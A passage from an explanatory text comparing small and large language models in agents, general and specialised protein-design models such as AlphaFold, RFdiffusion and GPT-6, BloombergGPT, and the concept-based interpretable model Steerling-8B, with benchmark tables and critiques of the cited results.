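Such errors are common even in good models. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tests whether agents skip a tool they need, ignore its result or invent information, and the best of 19 models avoided all these faults in 86.33% of cases. Automatic checks help only partly, because an answer in the right format can still be wrong. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) warns that relying heavily on such checks can hide reasoning errors.

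The example also assumes that all calls cost the same. In the home-automation agent, 81% of the spending on hosted models went to the call that controls devices, because its prompt lists every device and averages 28,000 tokens. The share of calls moved to a small model can therefore be very different from those calls' share of the spending.

### Two objections

Belcak and colleagues answer two main objections. The first is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks, because general understanding grows with size. They reply that scaling laws compare models with the same architecture, while small models can use different ones. They add that developers can fine-tune a small model for the task or let it reason for longer, and that agents split complex problems into steps so simple that deep understanding adds little.

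The reply about fine-tuning is the most convincing, because an agent needs a model that does the job reliably, not necessarily the best one available. The point about architecture is weaker, since large models can have better designs too. Splitting a problem into simple steps also requires understanding the whole problem, so the difficulty may just move to the model that splits it.

The second objection is economic. A provider of large models keeps its servers busy by pooling many customers' requests, whereas a company that runs its own specialised model may leave its server idle most of the time and must pay people to maintain it. If a small model costs a twentieth as much per call as a large one when its server is fully used, it costs the same per call at 5% use. Belcak and colleagues accept that the objection is valid and that the answer depends on the case. They expect better scheduling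 software and falling set-up costs to help, citing NVIDIA's own Dynamo as one example. NVIDIA also sells software for the conversion, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Companies can avoid idle servers by renting a small model from a cloud provider and paying by the token, which is easiest if they leave the model's parameters unchanged.

The authors promised to publish all the criticism they received. In January 2026, NVIDIA's page for it contained one admiring letter and a note about a backlog. Experiments by others have provided better evidence.

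### A test in a working agent

Kasnesis and colleagues tested the idea on Wactorz. They tried nine models, none of them fine-tuned, on each type of call, using 280 test cases from a household and an office. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models, rounded to whole numbers. The Claude models ran on Anthropic's servers and the others on a local machine.

| Model | Sorting requests | Choosing a label | Controlling devices | Planning | Writing code |
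|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61 | 79 | 62 | 30 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 92 | 96 | 82 | 50 | 80 |
| Gemma4 12B | 86 | 89 | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Gemma4 26B | 92 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 93 | 99 | 84 | 100 |

For sorting and labelling, models with four billion parameters were about as good as the best. Writing code was the only job where the difference between Gemma4 26B and Sonnet 5 was statistically significant. In controlling devices, Sonnet 5 was right in all five cases where the two disagreed, which suggests a real difference that the test was too small to confirm. The two Gemma models that come close to Sonnet 5 at this task exceed the usual 10-billion-parameter limit for a small model.

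Average scores hid a more serious problem, which was that some models often misjudged whether to act. Some requests named a device that the building did not have, and the right response was to do nothing. Gemma4 E2B, the smallest Gemma model in the test, still issued a command in 87.2% of these cases. By contrast, Qwen3.5 4B did nothing in 72.7% of the cases where it should have acted. When models wrongly responded to a request for a missing device, 76% of their commands named a real device in the building. The harness could not have caught these errors by checking that the device exists, so they would go unnoticed until someone saw that the wrong device had changed.

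The researchers then ran the whole agent, and a person judged each outcome. Excluding three cases affected by faults outside the models, the agent succeeded in 39 of 43 cases when a frontier model handled every call. It also succeeded in 39 when the frontier model did only the planning and programming, and spending on hosted models fell from $2.47 to $0.70. With local models alone, it succeeded in 35. These results support Belcak and colleagues' proposal of a mixed system, though they come from one site and one judge, who knew which system was running. The costs also exclude electricity and the local computer, a specialised machine with 128 GB of memory.

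### Harder tasks

Small models do much worse when a task is long or unfamiliar. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, compared two related models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion parameters and GLM-4.7 has 355 billion. On problems that would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes, the smaller model solved 62% and the larger 77%. On those that would take more than an hour, the smaller solved 2% and the larger 36%.

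The researchers used these recorded runs to simulate an agent that tries the small model first and starts again with the large one if the small one fails or runs out of time. The agent used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone and solved slightly more problems, but the average time per problem rose from 42 to 85 minutes. The saving is much smaller than in the cost example because the agent makes two full attempts whenever the small model fails.

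Even this saving depends on catching every failure. In the simulation, the agent used the benchmark's own scoring tests to detect when the small model had failed. A programmer with a new bug rarely has such tests, so a plausible but wrong repair would often get through. Part of the agent's higher score also comes from these tests, because they allowed a second attempt at every problem the small model failed, while the large model on its own had only one attempt at each problem.

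In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the harness instead of the model for seven routine business tasks, including auditing attendance records, approving budgets and testing websites. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.7% on average at $1.74 per task, while Gemma4 26B scored 31.4% in the same harness. The researchers then had Gemini study Gemma's failures and rewrite the harness. For budget approval, Gemini wrote out a fixed plan, removed unneeded tools, and added a check that stops the model from sending the same message twice. The new harnesses raised Gemma's average to 80.2% at $0.07 per task. Rewriting a harness cost $20 and paid for itself after 13 runs on average.

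The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because Gemini used the standard harness throughout. Gemma4 26B scored only 45.6% on managing a shopping website, compared with Gemini's 76.7%. Ministral 3 8B, the only one of the three small models below 10 billion parameters, improved from 9.5% to 25.0% and solved none of the tasks in two of the seven categories. The method also depends on repetition. When Yang and colleagues mixed more kinds of workflow into two of the tasks, accuracy with the new harnesses fell from 89.1% to 68.0%.

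### A small model in charge of large ones

A small model can also direct the work and call larger models as tools. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, from a team that includes several authors of the position paper, trained Qwen3-8B to do this with reinforcement learning. They call the result Orchestrator-8B. During training, the model attempts each task several times, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A correct one earns

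reward = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

where each m measures something about the attempt, such as its cost, its speed or how often it used a certain tool, and each p states how much the user cares about it.

They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions; FRAMES, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. "Basic tools" are functions such as search and running code. Scores are percentages, and cost is the average per question on HLE and FRAMES.

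| Model in charge | Available tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | basic | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | basic and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | basic and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | basic and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |

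Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5, a frontier model at the time, at less than a third of the cost. But most of its ability comes from the models it calls, including GPT-5. On HLE, access to larger models added 26 points to Qwen3-8B's score, and training added 6.5. Training had a larger effect on cost, because the untrained model called GPT-5 six times per task and the trained one 1.6 times. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored 84.2% on τ²-Bench, which is higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, though Su and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

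When GPT-5 and the other models were replaced with ones that Orchestrator had not seen in training, its scores fell to 22.0% on HLE and 48.8% on τ²-Bench, and the cost rose to 34.8 cents. It still did better than every other model given the same tools to manage. A well-trained small model can therefore choose which larger model to use, but the system can do little beyond what those larger models can do.

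### How far small models depend on large ones

Small models also depend on large ones before they ever run in an agent, mainly through distillation. In the simplest form, a large model carries out many tasks while a program records its reasoning, tool calls and answers. The small model then learns to predict this text token by token, just as a base model learns from ordinary text. A richer form compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token v and minimises

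−Σ p_large(v) · ln p_small(v)

so that the small model also learns which other tokens would have been nearly as good. This requires the large model's full probabilities, which companies with closed models rarely provide, so recorded text is the usual material for agents.

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded agent runs, which raised its average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. The choice of recorded tasks could change the score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified by up to 30 points.

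A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared teachers using 8,100 successful runs from each on the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest teacher at solving tasks, yet its students were the strongest. Skill still matters for producing enough good examples. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro completed 69% to 85% of its web tasks, depending on the site, while Gemini 3 Flash completed only 17% to 53%.

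Reinforcement learning makes small models less dependent on larger ones, because they learn from their own attempts. Larger models still tend to prepare the exercises or mark the answers. Su and colleagues used language models to write training tasks and GPT-5 to judge answers. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to use tools, with exercises that a 31-billion-parameter model helped generate. Replacing that model with another of similar size changed most scores by less than 1.5 points, although Qwen3-4B lost 6.4 points on one test.

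*AgenticQwen* (2026) describes small agents trained on data from other Qwen models, which wrote the tasks, simulated the environment and judged the results. The agents did well at tool use, but long web searches involved more text than even the 30-billion-parameter version could take in. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* cites an earlier project, InSTA, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model outperformed, on narrower work, the 235-billion-parameter model that had taught it.

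## Specialised protein models and general models that design proteins

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, predicts their shapes and is one of the best-known successes of specialised AI. Other specialised models design proteins that don't exist in nature. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design proteins too. If Sutton's Bitter Lesson holds, general models should eventually outperform specialised ones, but so far they have taken over only part of the work.

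### Folding and design

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do, such as which other molecules it can bind. Structure prediction means working out the position of each atom from the string.

Protein design works in the opposite direction. A designer starts with a function, such as blocking a receptor that a tumour depends on, chooses a shape that could do this, and looks for a sequence that folds into that shape. A chain of 100 residues has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about 10¹³⁰, which is far too many to search without guidance.

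Data on protein structures are scarce because a laboratory may need months or years to determine one. When DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the public archive held about 170,000 structures.

### What AlphaFold 2 builds in

John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described the system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). AlphaFold has about 93 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Its designers built three kinds of knowledge about proteins into it.

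The first comes from evolution. Before the network runs, a program searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so residues whose columns in the alignment change together are probably close to each other.

The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues. Distances in space must satisfy

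d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j)

so if residue k is close to both i and j, then i and j cannot be far apart. The main part of the network, called the Evoformer, updates the entry for i and j using the entries that link each of them to every third residue k. This pushes the table towards distances that could exist together in three dimensions. The alignment and the table exchange information in each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks.

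Finally, a structure module turns the table into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. Its calculations give the same structure however the protein is turned, so the network doesn't have to learn this from examples. Like the Tiny Recursive Model, AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back in and runs again, three times by default.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how many residues lie close to their true positions. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was 2.8. The contest also ranks teams by adding up how far they beat the average entry on each protein. AlphaFold 2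 scored 244.0 on this ranking and the runner-up 92.1, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the first AlphaFold won the previous contest, in 2018, by only 68.3 to 48.2. That version used a more ordinary image-processing network to predict distances between residues, then a separate optimisation step to find a matching shape. DeepMind's big advance two years later came mainly from a better-suited architecture. Because that architecture relies on the alignment, AlphaFold 2 does much worse on proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, whose alignments contain too little evidence.

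### What AlphaFold 3 dropped

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and drug molecules. DeepMind replaced the structure module, which had rigid residues and a built-in treatment of rotation, with a diffusion model, and dropped the explicit penalties for chemically impossible bonds. The diffusion model, a type also used in many image generators, starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise step by step. It learns to handle rotation from randomly rotated copies of each training structure. The alignment has a much smaller role, but the table of pairs and its three-way updates remain.

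So part of the built-in geometry was unnecessary, as Sutton would have predicted. But the new model sometimes produces mirror-image versions of molecular parts or atoms that overlap, and it tended to produce neat structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. To reduce the last problem, DeepMind trained it on predictions from the previous, more specialised generation of AlphaFold, in which such stretches appear as loose ribbons.

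Specialised models can also benefit from scale. While developing GPT-4b micro, a protein model it presented in 2025, OpenAI found that performance improved predictably with model size and training data, much as it does for language models. OpenAI also warned that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

### RFdiffusion

David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, one of the most widely used design tools, in 2023. It is most often used to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. The group built it by retraining a structure-prediction network to remove noise. Given the target's structure and the spot to attach to, RFdiffusion starts from randomly placed residues and gradually moves them into a shape that fits. A second specialised model, ProteinMPNN, proposes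 sequences for that shape. AlphaFold 2 then predicts how each sequence will fold and bind, and researchers test in the laboratory only the designs whose predicted structure matches the intended one.

In the original tests on five targets, 19% of the designs bound their target, with fewer than 100 tested per target. Earlier campaigns had screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find any binders.

### What GPT-6 did

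OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes models that design proteins by reasoning in words and writing ordinary code. For the target IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells, the model first proposed how a small protein might interact with the receptor. It then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and residues that would support this interaction.

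OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested the proteins. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed binders for five human proteins (PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A), and 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) showed evidence of binding (Faisal, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, 2026). GPT-6.2 supplied only the three-dimensional shapes for this experiment. Specialised models then chose the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, 2026).

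In a second round, GPT-6.2 wrote sequences itself, but for proteins whose general form already existed. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of 182 versions (70%) bound their target. Of 272 redesigned pieces from five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher because the model was altering proteins that already worked. GPT-6.2 has designed new shapes and new sequences that worked in laboratory tests, but neither round tested a new binder designed by the model from start to finish.

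OpenAI's strongest results come from computer tests and from an internal model that the public cannot use. On MotifBench, which tests whether a model can design a protein around a given fragment, 43.7% of the internal model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports that the internal model also beat the specialised model Proteina at producing a requested overall fold, by 18.9% to 17.1%. OpenAI acknowledges that memorised material may have raised some of the benchmark scores. RFdiffusion was also three years old at the time of the comparison, and its makers have since released newer versions, including *RFD4-Proteina*, from the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA.

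GPT-6 is still weak at AlphaFold's task, predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence. However, *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) found that frontier models could predict a protein's function from its raw sequence with accuracy well above chance. The study did not compare the models with specialised tools, and the models gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

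### A general model that runs the specialised tools

Anthropic tried a different division of labour three months before OpenAI's announcement. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two Claude models a 16,000-word guide to running a design campaign, a cloud computing budget and a list of targets. Claude read up on each target, decided where on it the binders should attach, installed open-source design tools and chose 30 designs per target for testing. People made no design decisions after the start. Of 1,320 designs for 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 targets had at least one design that bound.

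Specialised models produced all the shapes and sequences. RFdiffusion3, a successor of RFdiffusion, was one of ten shape generators, and a variant of ProteinMPNN generated most of the sequences. Claude made the decisions and did the work that a human designer normally would. The closest comparison with people is for RBX1, a protein for which an open competition had found 9 binders among 245 designs. Claude found 28 among 90, and its best one bound about 11 times as tightly as the competition's winner when a laboratory measured both on the same plate. However, Claude's reading material included reports from earlier design competitions, so it may have benefited from what human designers had already learned. No human team worked with the same tools and budget.

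| | RFdiffusion, 2023 | GPT-6.2, first round | Claude campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | RFdiffusion | GPT-6.2 | ten specialised tools |
| Sequence | ProteinMPNN | specialised model | specialised tools |
| Choice of designs to test | AlphaFold 2 and people | specialised models | Claude, using specialised predictors |
| Share that bound | 19% | 10.9% | 27% |

### Why the success rates are not comparable

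The rates in the last row depend on much more than the quality of the designs, so they don't reliably rank the three systems. Targets differ greatly in difficulty. According to oaoage, 18 of GPT-6.2's 35 binders were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. If OpenAI divided the designs evenly, with about 64 per target, the success rate was 28% for IL-17A and under 2% for TrkA. Replacing one target with another could therefore change the average more than using a better model would.

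Laboratories also draw the line between binding and not binding in different places. The strength of binding is usually given as K_D, the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied. In the simplest case, the occupied share at concentration c is

c / (c + K_D)

A weak binder with a K_D of 5 micromolar fills 67% of the sites at 10 micromolar but only 17% at 1 micromolar, so whether a laboratory counts it as a success can depend on the concentration it tests. The two companies that tested Claude's designs used different criteria, so Shanehsazzadeh had to relabel one company's results from the raw measurements.

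Stricter selection raises the rate too. Of the designs that Claude ranked first for each target, 49% bound, compared with 27% of all the designs. A team that sends only its top-ranked designs to the laboratory will report a much higher rate than one that sends 30 per target, even if their methods are identical. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own 10.9% rate, which it concedes is below RFdiffusion's published rate.

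A fair test compares models on the same targets, in the same laboratory and under the same selection rules. *Latent-X* (2025) reports such a comparison of its specialised design model with RFdiffusion and DeepMind's design system AlphaProteo, in which Latent-X had the higher success rates. Developers who test their own product have an interest in the outcome, but we would learn far more about GPT-6.2 from a test of this kind than from the 10.9% figure.

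### BloombergGPT

Finance is an earlier case in which specialisation did not last. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, including news, company filings and documents from Bloomberg's own archives. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Training took roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, somewhat fewer than for GPT-3 and about a hundredth as many as for GPT-4, which came out the same month.

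Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on several similar tasks. GPT-4 scored about 86 out of 100 at judging whether financial news was positive or negative, while BloombergGPT scored 51. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations. The comparison is rough because Bloomberg never released the model, so the researchers had to use its published scores. They also found that small models fine-tuned for one job, such as labelling headlines, could beat GPT-4, which fits the results for small models in agents.

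### When specialisation lasts

BloombergGPT's specialisation was mainly in its training data. Financial reports are written in ordinary language, and a general model learns most of what it needs for them from other text. Once GPT-4 could reason better about any document, Bloomberg's extra data could not make up the difference. AlphaFold 2 was specialised for the form of its problem. Its data are alignments and coordinates, there are few solved examples, and geometry rules out most wrong answers before training begins. That kind of advantage is harder for a general model to gain from text, and GPT-6 remains weakest at structure prediction.

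Specialised models are also cheaper to run. A design campaign generates and scores far more candidates than it tests in the lab, and a network of AlphaFold 2's size can check one in minutes on a single graphics processor. A frontier model that reasons at length and writes new code for each candidate would have to be much better to be worth using for every check.

General models are better at reading papers, weighing options and turning a goal stated in words into a plan. Only specialised tools used to be able to design protein shapes, but OpenAI's internal model suggests that this is changing. For now, general models still use specialised tools for the steps they do badly or expensively, and some developers have begun to build tools for general models to use. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) presents Prompteina, a specialised model that takes instructions in plain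 English. An AI agent produced designs with better predicted binding when it used Prompteina than when it used existing tools. Laboratory tests confirmed binders for GM2A, a protein for which nobody had reported a newly designed binder.

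## Steerling-8B: a language model built around named concepts

Steerling-8B is an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Just before it scores the tokens it could write, it breaks its internal state into a sum of parts. About 33,000 of these parts are named concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". A user can see how much each concept raised or lowered a token's score, and can reduce a concept's influence. Researchers had previously tried most designs of this kind only on much smaller models.

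### Explaining a black box, or not building one

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for interpretable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. A black box is a model too complicated for anyone to follow. Developers often explain a black box with a second, simpler model, but the two must sometimes disagree, since otherwise the simpler model could replace the black box. If they agree in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Some US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as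 COMPAS did.

The columns of the table in that example already mean something to people. A language model's input is a string of tokens and its internal state is a list of unlabelled numbers, so designers have to supply the meaningful parts. One way to do this is a concept bottleneck. In the original version, from 2020, one network estimates features such as wing colour and beak shape from a photograph of a bird, and a second network predicts the species from those features alone. A person can correct a wrong feature and see whether the answer changes. But the second network can't use anything in the photograph that the list of features leaves out. Later versions therefore added a side channel for the missing information, which makes them more accurate but harder to interpret.

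*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretable designs into five families. Functional transparency uses operations that people can read as mathematics, such as adding up a separate curve for each input. Concept alignment, which includes concept bottlenecks, ties parts of the model to human concepts. Representational decomposability splits the internal state into separable pieces, for example one vector for each sense of a word. Explicit modularisation sends each input to visible specialist modules. Latent sparsity induction makes the model work with few active connections, as weight-sparse transformers do. The field has no agreed way to measure whether any of these designs makes a model easier to understand.

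### Atlas: labelling the training text

Steerling can learn named concepts only if its training text is labelled. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the main paper on the model, describes Atlas, the system that produced the labels. Other AI models did nearly all the labelling, in three stages.

1. The company sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, covering its topic, purpose and tone. This gave 14 million different tags.
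2. A clustering program grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Mistral Small scored the clusters for coherence, and the company discarded about 17,000 of 80,000. Mistral Small then named the rest, and further passes merged near-duplicates.
3. The company trained a much smaller labeller, based on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks. It then labelled the whole collection, about 11 billion chunks and 1.5 trillion tokens.

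The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, and 38% of those are scientific. The rest include about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and 8 categories relevant to alignment.

Mistral Small also rated the results on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The concepts derived from its own tags averaged 3.50, and those from the small labeller averaged 2.94. A typical label in Steerling's training data is therefore only moderately related to its text. In checks on 50 chunks, people rated the tags and concepts from the first two stages slightly higher than Mistral Small did, but they did not check the small labeller's output.

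### From the backbone to the output

Steerling's backbone is a 32-layer transformer that writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts as all blanks, which the model fills in over several steps, in any order, before it moves on to the next block. It learns to do this by restoring tokens that the training program has blanked out. This makes it a diffusion model, with blanks in place of the random noise that AlphaFold 3 removes. Guide Labs chose the design partly because a concept usually spans several words.

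For each position, the backbone produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary language model would use h directly to score every token in its vocabulary. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from the 33,732 known concepts. Each has a direction Kᵢ, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The model multiplies each direction by its activation and adds the results to get k. It computes the second part, u, the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which it forms during training without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at any position.

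The last step from h to the scores is linear, so the score splits as well. For a token y with output weights W_y,

score(y) = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

where Uⱼ is the direction of unknown concept j, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. Each term is one concept's contribution.

Suppose the model has to complete "After the storm he went to the bank to check his …", and only "boat" and "account" are likely. The table uses three invented concepts. "Pull" is Kᵢ · W_y, the effect of a fully active concept on a word.

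| Part | Activation | Pull on "boat" | Contribution to "boat" | Pull on "account" | Contribution to "account" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers and boating | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Personal finance | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Storm damage | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unknown concepts and residual | – | – | 0.4 | – | 0.3 |
| **Score** | | | **3.2** | | **1.4** |

"Boat" leads by 1.8 points, which gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.8), or 86%. If a user sets "Rivers and boating" to zero, the score for "boat" falls to 0.5, the score for "account" rises to 2.3, and the probability of "boat" drops to 14%.

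Part of that change is a side effect, because "account" gained 0.9 points only because the suppressed concept had counted against it. Guide Labs saw the same effect when it suppressed a publishing concept, which made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoint" more likely. Its remedy is to cancel a concept's effect only on the words it makes more likely. In the example, "account" would stay at 1.4 and "boat" would have a probability of 29%.

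### What training has to add

The formula is exact, but it would be exact even if the directions were random, because any list of numbers can be split into some chosen directions plus a residual. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) includes a diagram of Steerling's computation that makes this easy to see. Near the end, the model subtracts the concept information from its internal state to find the residual, then adds the concept information back. If nobody intervenes, the scores are the same as if the backbone had produced them directly. The concept names are therefore informative only if training has organised h around them.

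Several training goals push the model in that direction. Besides restoring the blanks, it has to recognise the labelled concepts. The labels apply to whole chunks, so the training program works out the probability that a concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

where k₁ to kₙ are the concept's activations at the chunk's n tokens. With three tokens at 0.5 each, the result is 87.5%. The unknown concepts have to account for what the known ones leave over, and a penalty discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. The program also deletes random parts of the residual, so that the model cannot depend on it too much.

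*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with no residual, which passed only the known and unknown concepts to the output. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, and leaving out the residual clearly reduced performance. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, where guessing gives 25%. The company therefore added a channel that nobody can read in return for better performance, as earlier researchers had done with concept bottlenecks for images.

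### Does the cost grow with scale?

A concept layer would be of little use in frontier models if it hurt performance more as models grew. To test whether it does, Guide Labs trained four families of models: ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. In the left-to-right models, the lowest loss at a given compute C fell as C^−0.060 without the layer and C^−0.070 with it. In the diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. The models with the layer started out worse but did not fall further behind, and the company concludes that interpretability carries a small, fixed performance penalty.

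The improvement is slightly faster because the layer holds back small models much more than large ones. The list of concepts is the same length in every model, so the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and about 4% in Steerling-8B.

The compute budgets listed in the company's appendix run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the company describes the experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B itself used 7.6 × 10²², roughly 250 times as much as the largest of these runs. The company reports no ordinary eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, so nobody has measured how much the layer reduces performance at the size of the released model.

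Each fitted curve includes a minimum loss, the E in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which should reflect how unpredictable text is. For the left-to-right models, this minimum is 1.86 without the concept layer and 1.19 with it, even though a concept layer cannot make text more predictable. The small runs probably don't determine the curve well enough to show where it levels off. Still, the curve for diffusion models with the layer predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a fairly good forecast so far beyond the small runs, but it tests only whether models with the layer scale predictably, not how much the layer raises the loss.

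Guide Labs also tracked four measures of interpretability: how well the model detects concepts, how much the known and unknown concepts overlap, how much of each score comes from concepts, and how well the words most strongly associated with each concept match its name. All four improved with compute, though with considerable scatter. But more compute did not always help during Steerling-8B's training. The match between words and names peaked in the first third of the run, and the overlap between known and unknown concepts rose sharply in the last third. The company attributes this rise to its training schedule, and later training partly reversed it.

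### Performance of the finished model

Steerling-8B first trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which took 320 A100 chips about 21 days. Assuming $1 to $2 per chip-hour, the 161,000 chip-hours would cost $160,000 to $320,000, excluding labelling and earlier experiments. Training blanked out a growing share of the text, up to about 80%, and scores on some knowledge and reasoning tests fell in the second half. Training on another 150 billion tokens, with less blanking and more mathematics and code, reversed most of the decline. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 29.8% to 46.4%.

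Guide Labs compares the result with six open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table includes five tests of general knowledge and reasoning and two of mathematics.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | General (5 tests) | Mathematics (2 tests) | All 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 61.8 | 26.2 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 64.0 | 8.7 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 64.3 | 11.7 | 49.3 |
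| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 76.9 | 43.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 70.4 | 35.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 71.1 | 32.4 | 60.0 |

Steerling scores 51.6 and these models average 57.8, so the company is right that it comes within about 10% of them on average. But it scores 23% below OLMo 2, the best of them. The company also says that Steerling beats the models with comparable budgets, which is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, another diffusion model. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from mathematics, which its extra training emphasised, and it scores slightly below both on the five general tests.

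All six rival models date from 2023 to early 2025, and they differ from Steerling in training data as well as design. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of a single factor, which is also true of Hooker's pairs of old and new models. It shows that a small company can train a usable model with a concept layer, but not how much better the same model would have been without one.

### How much of the output has a name?

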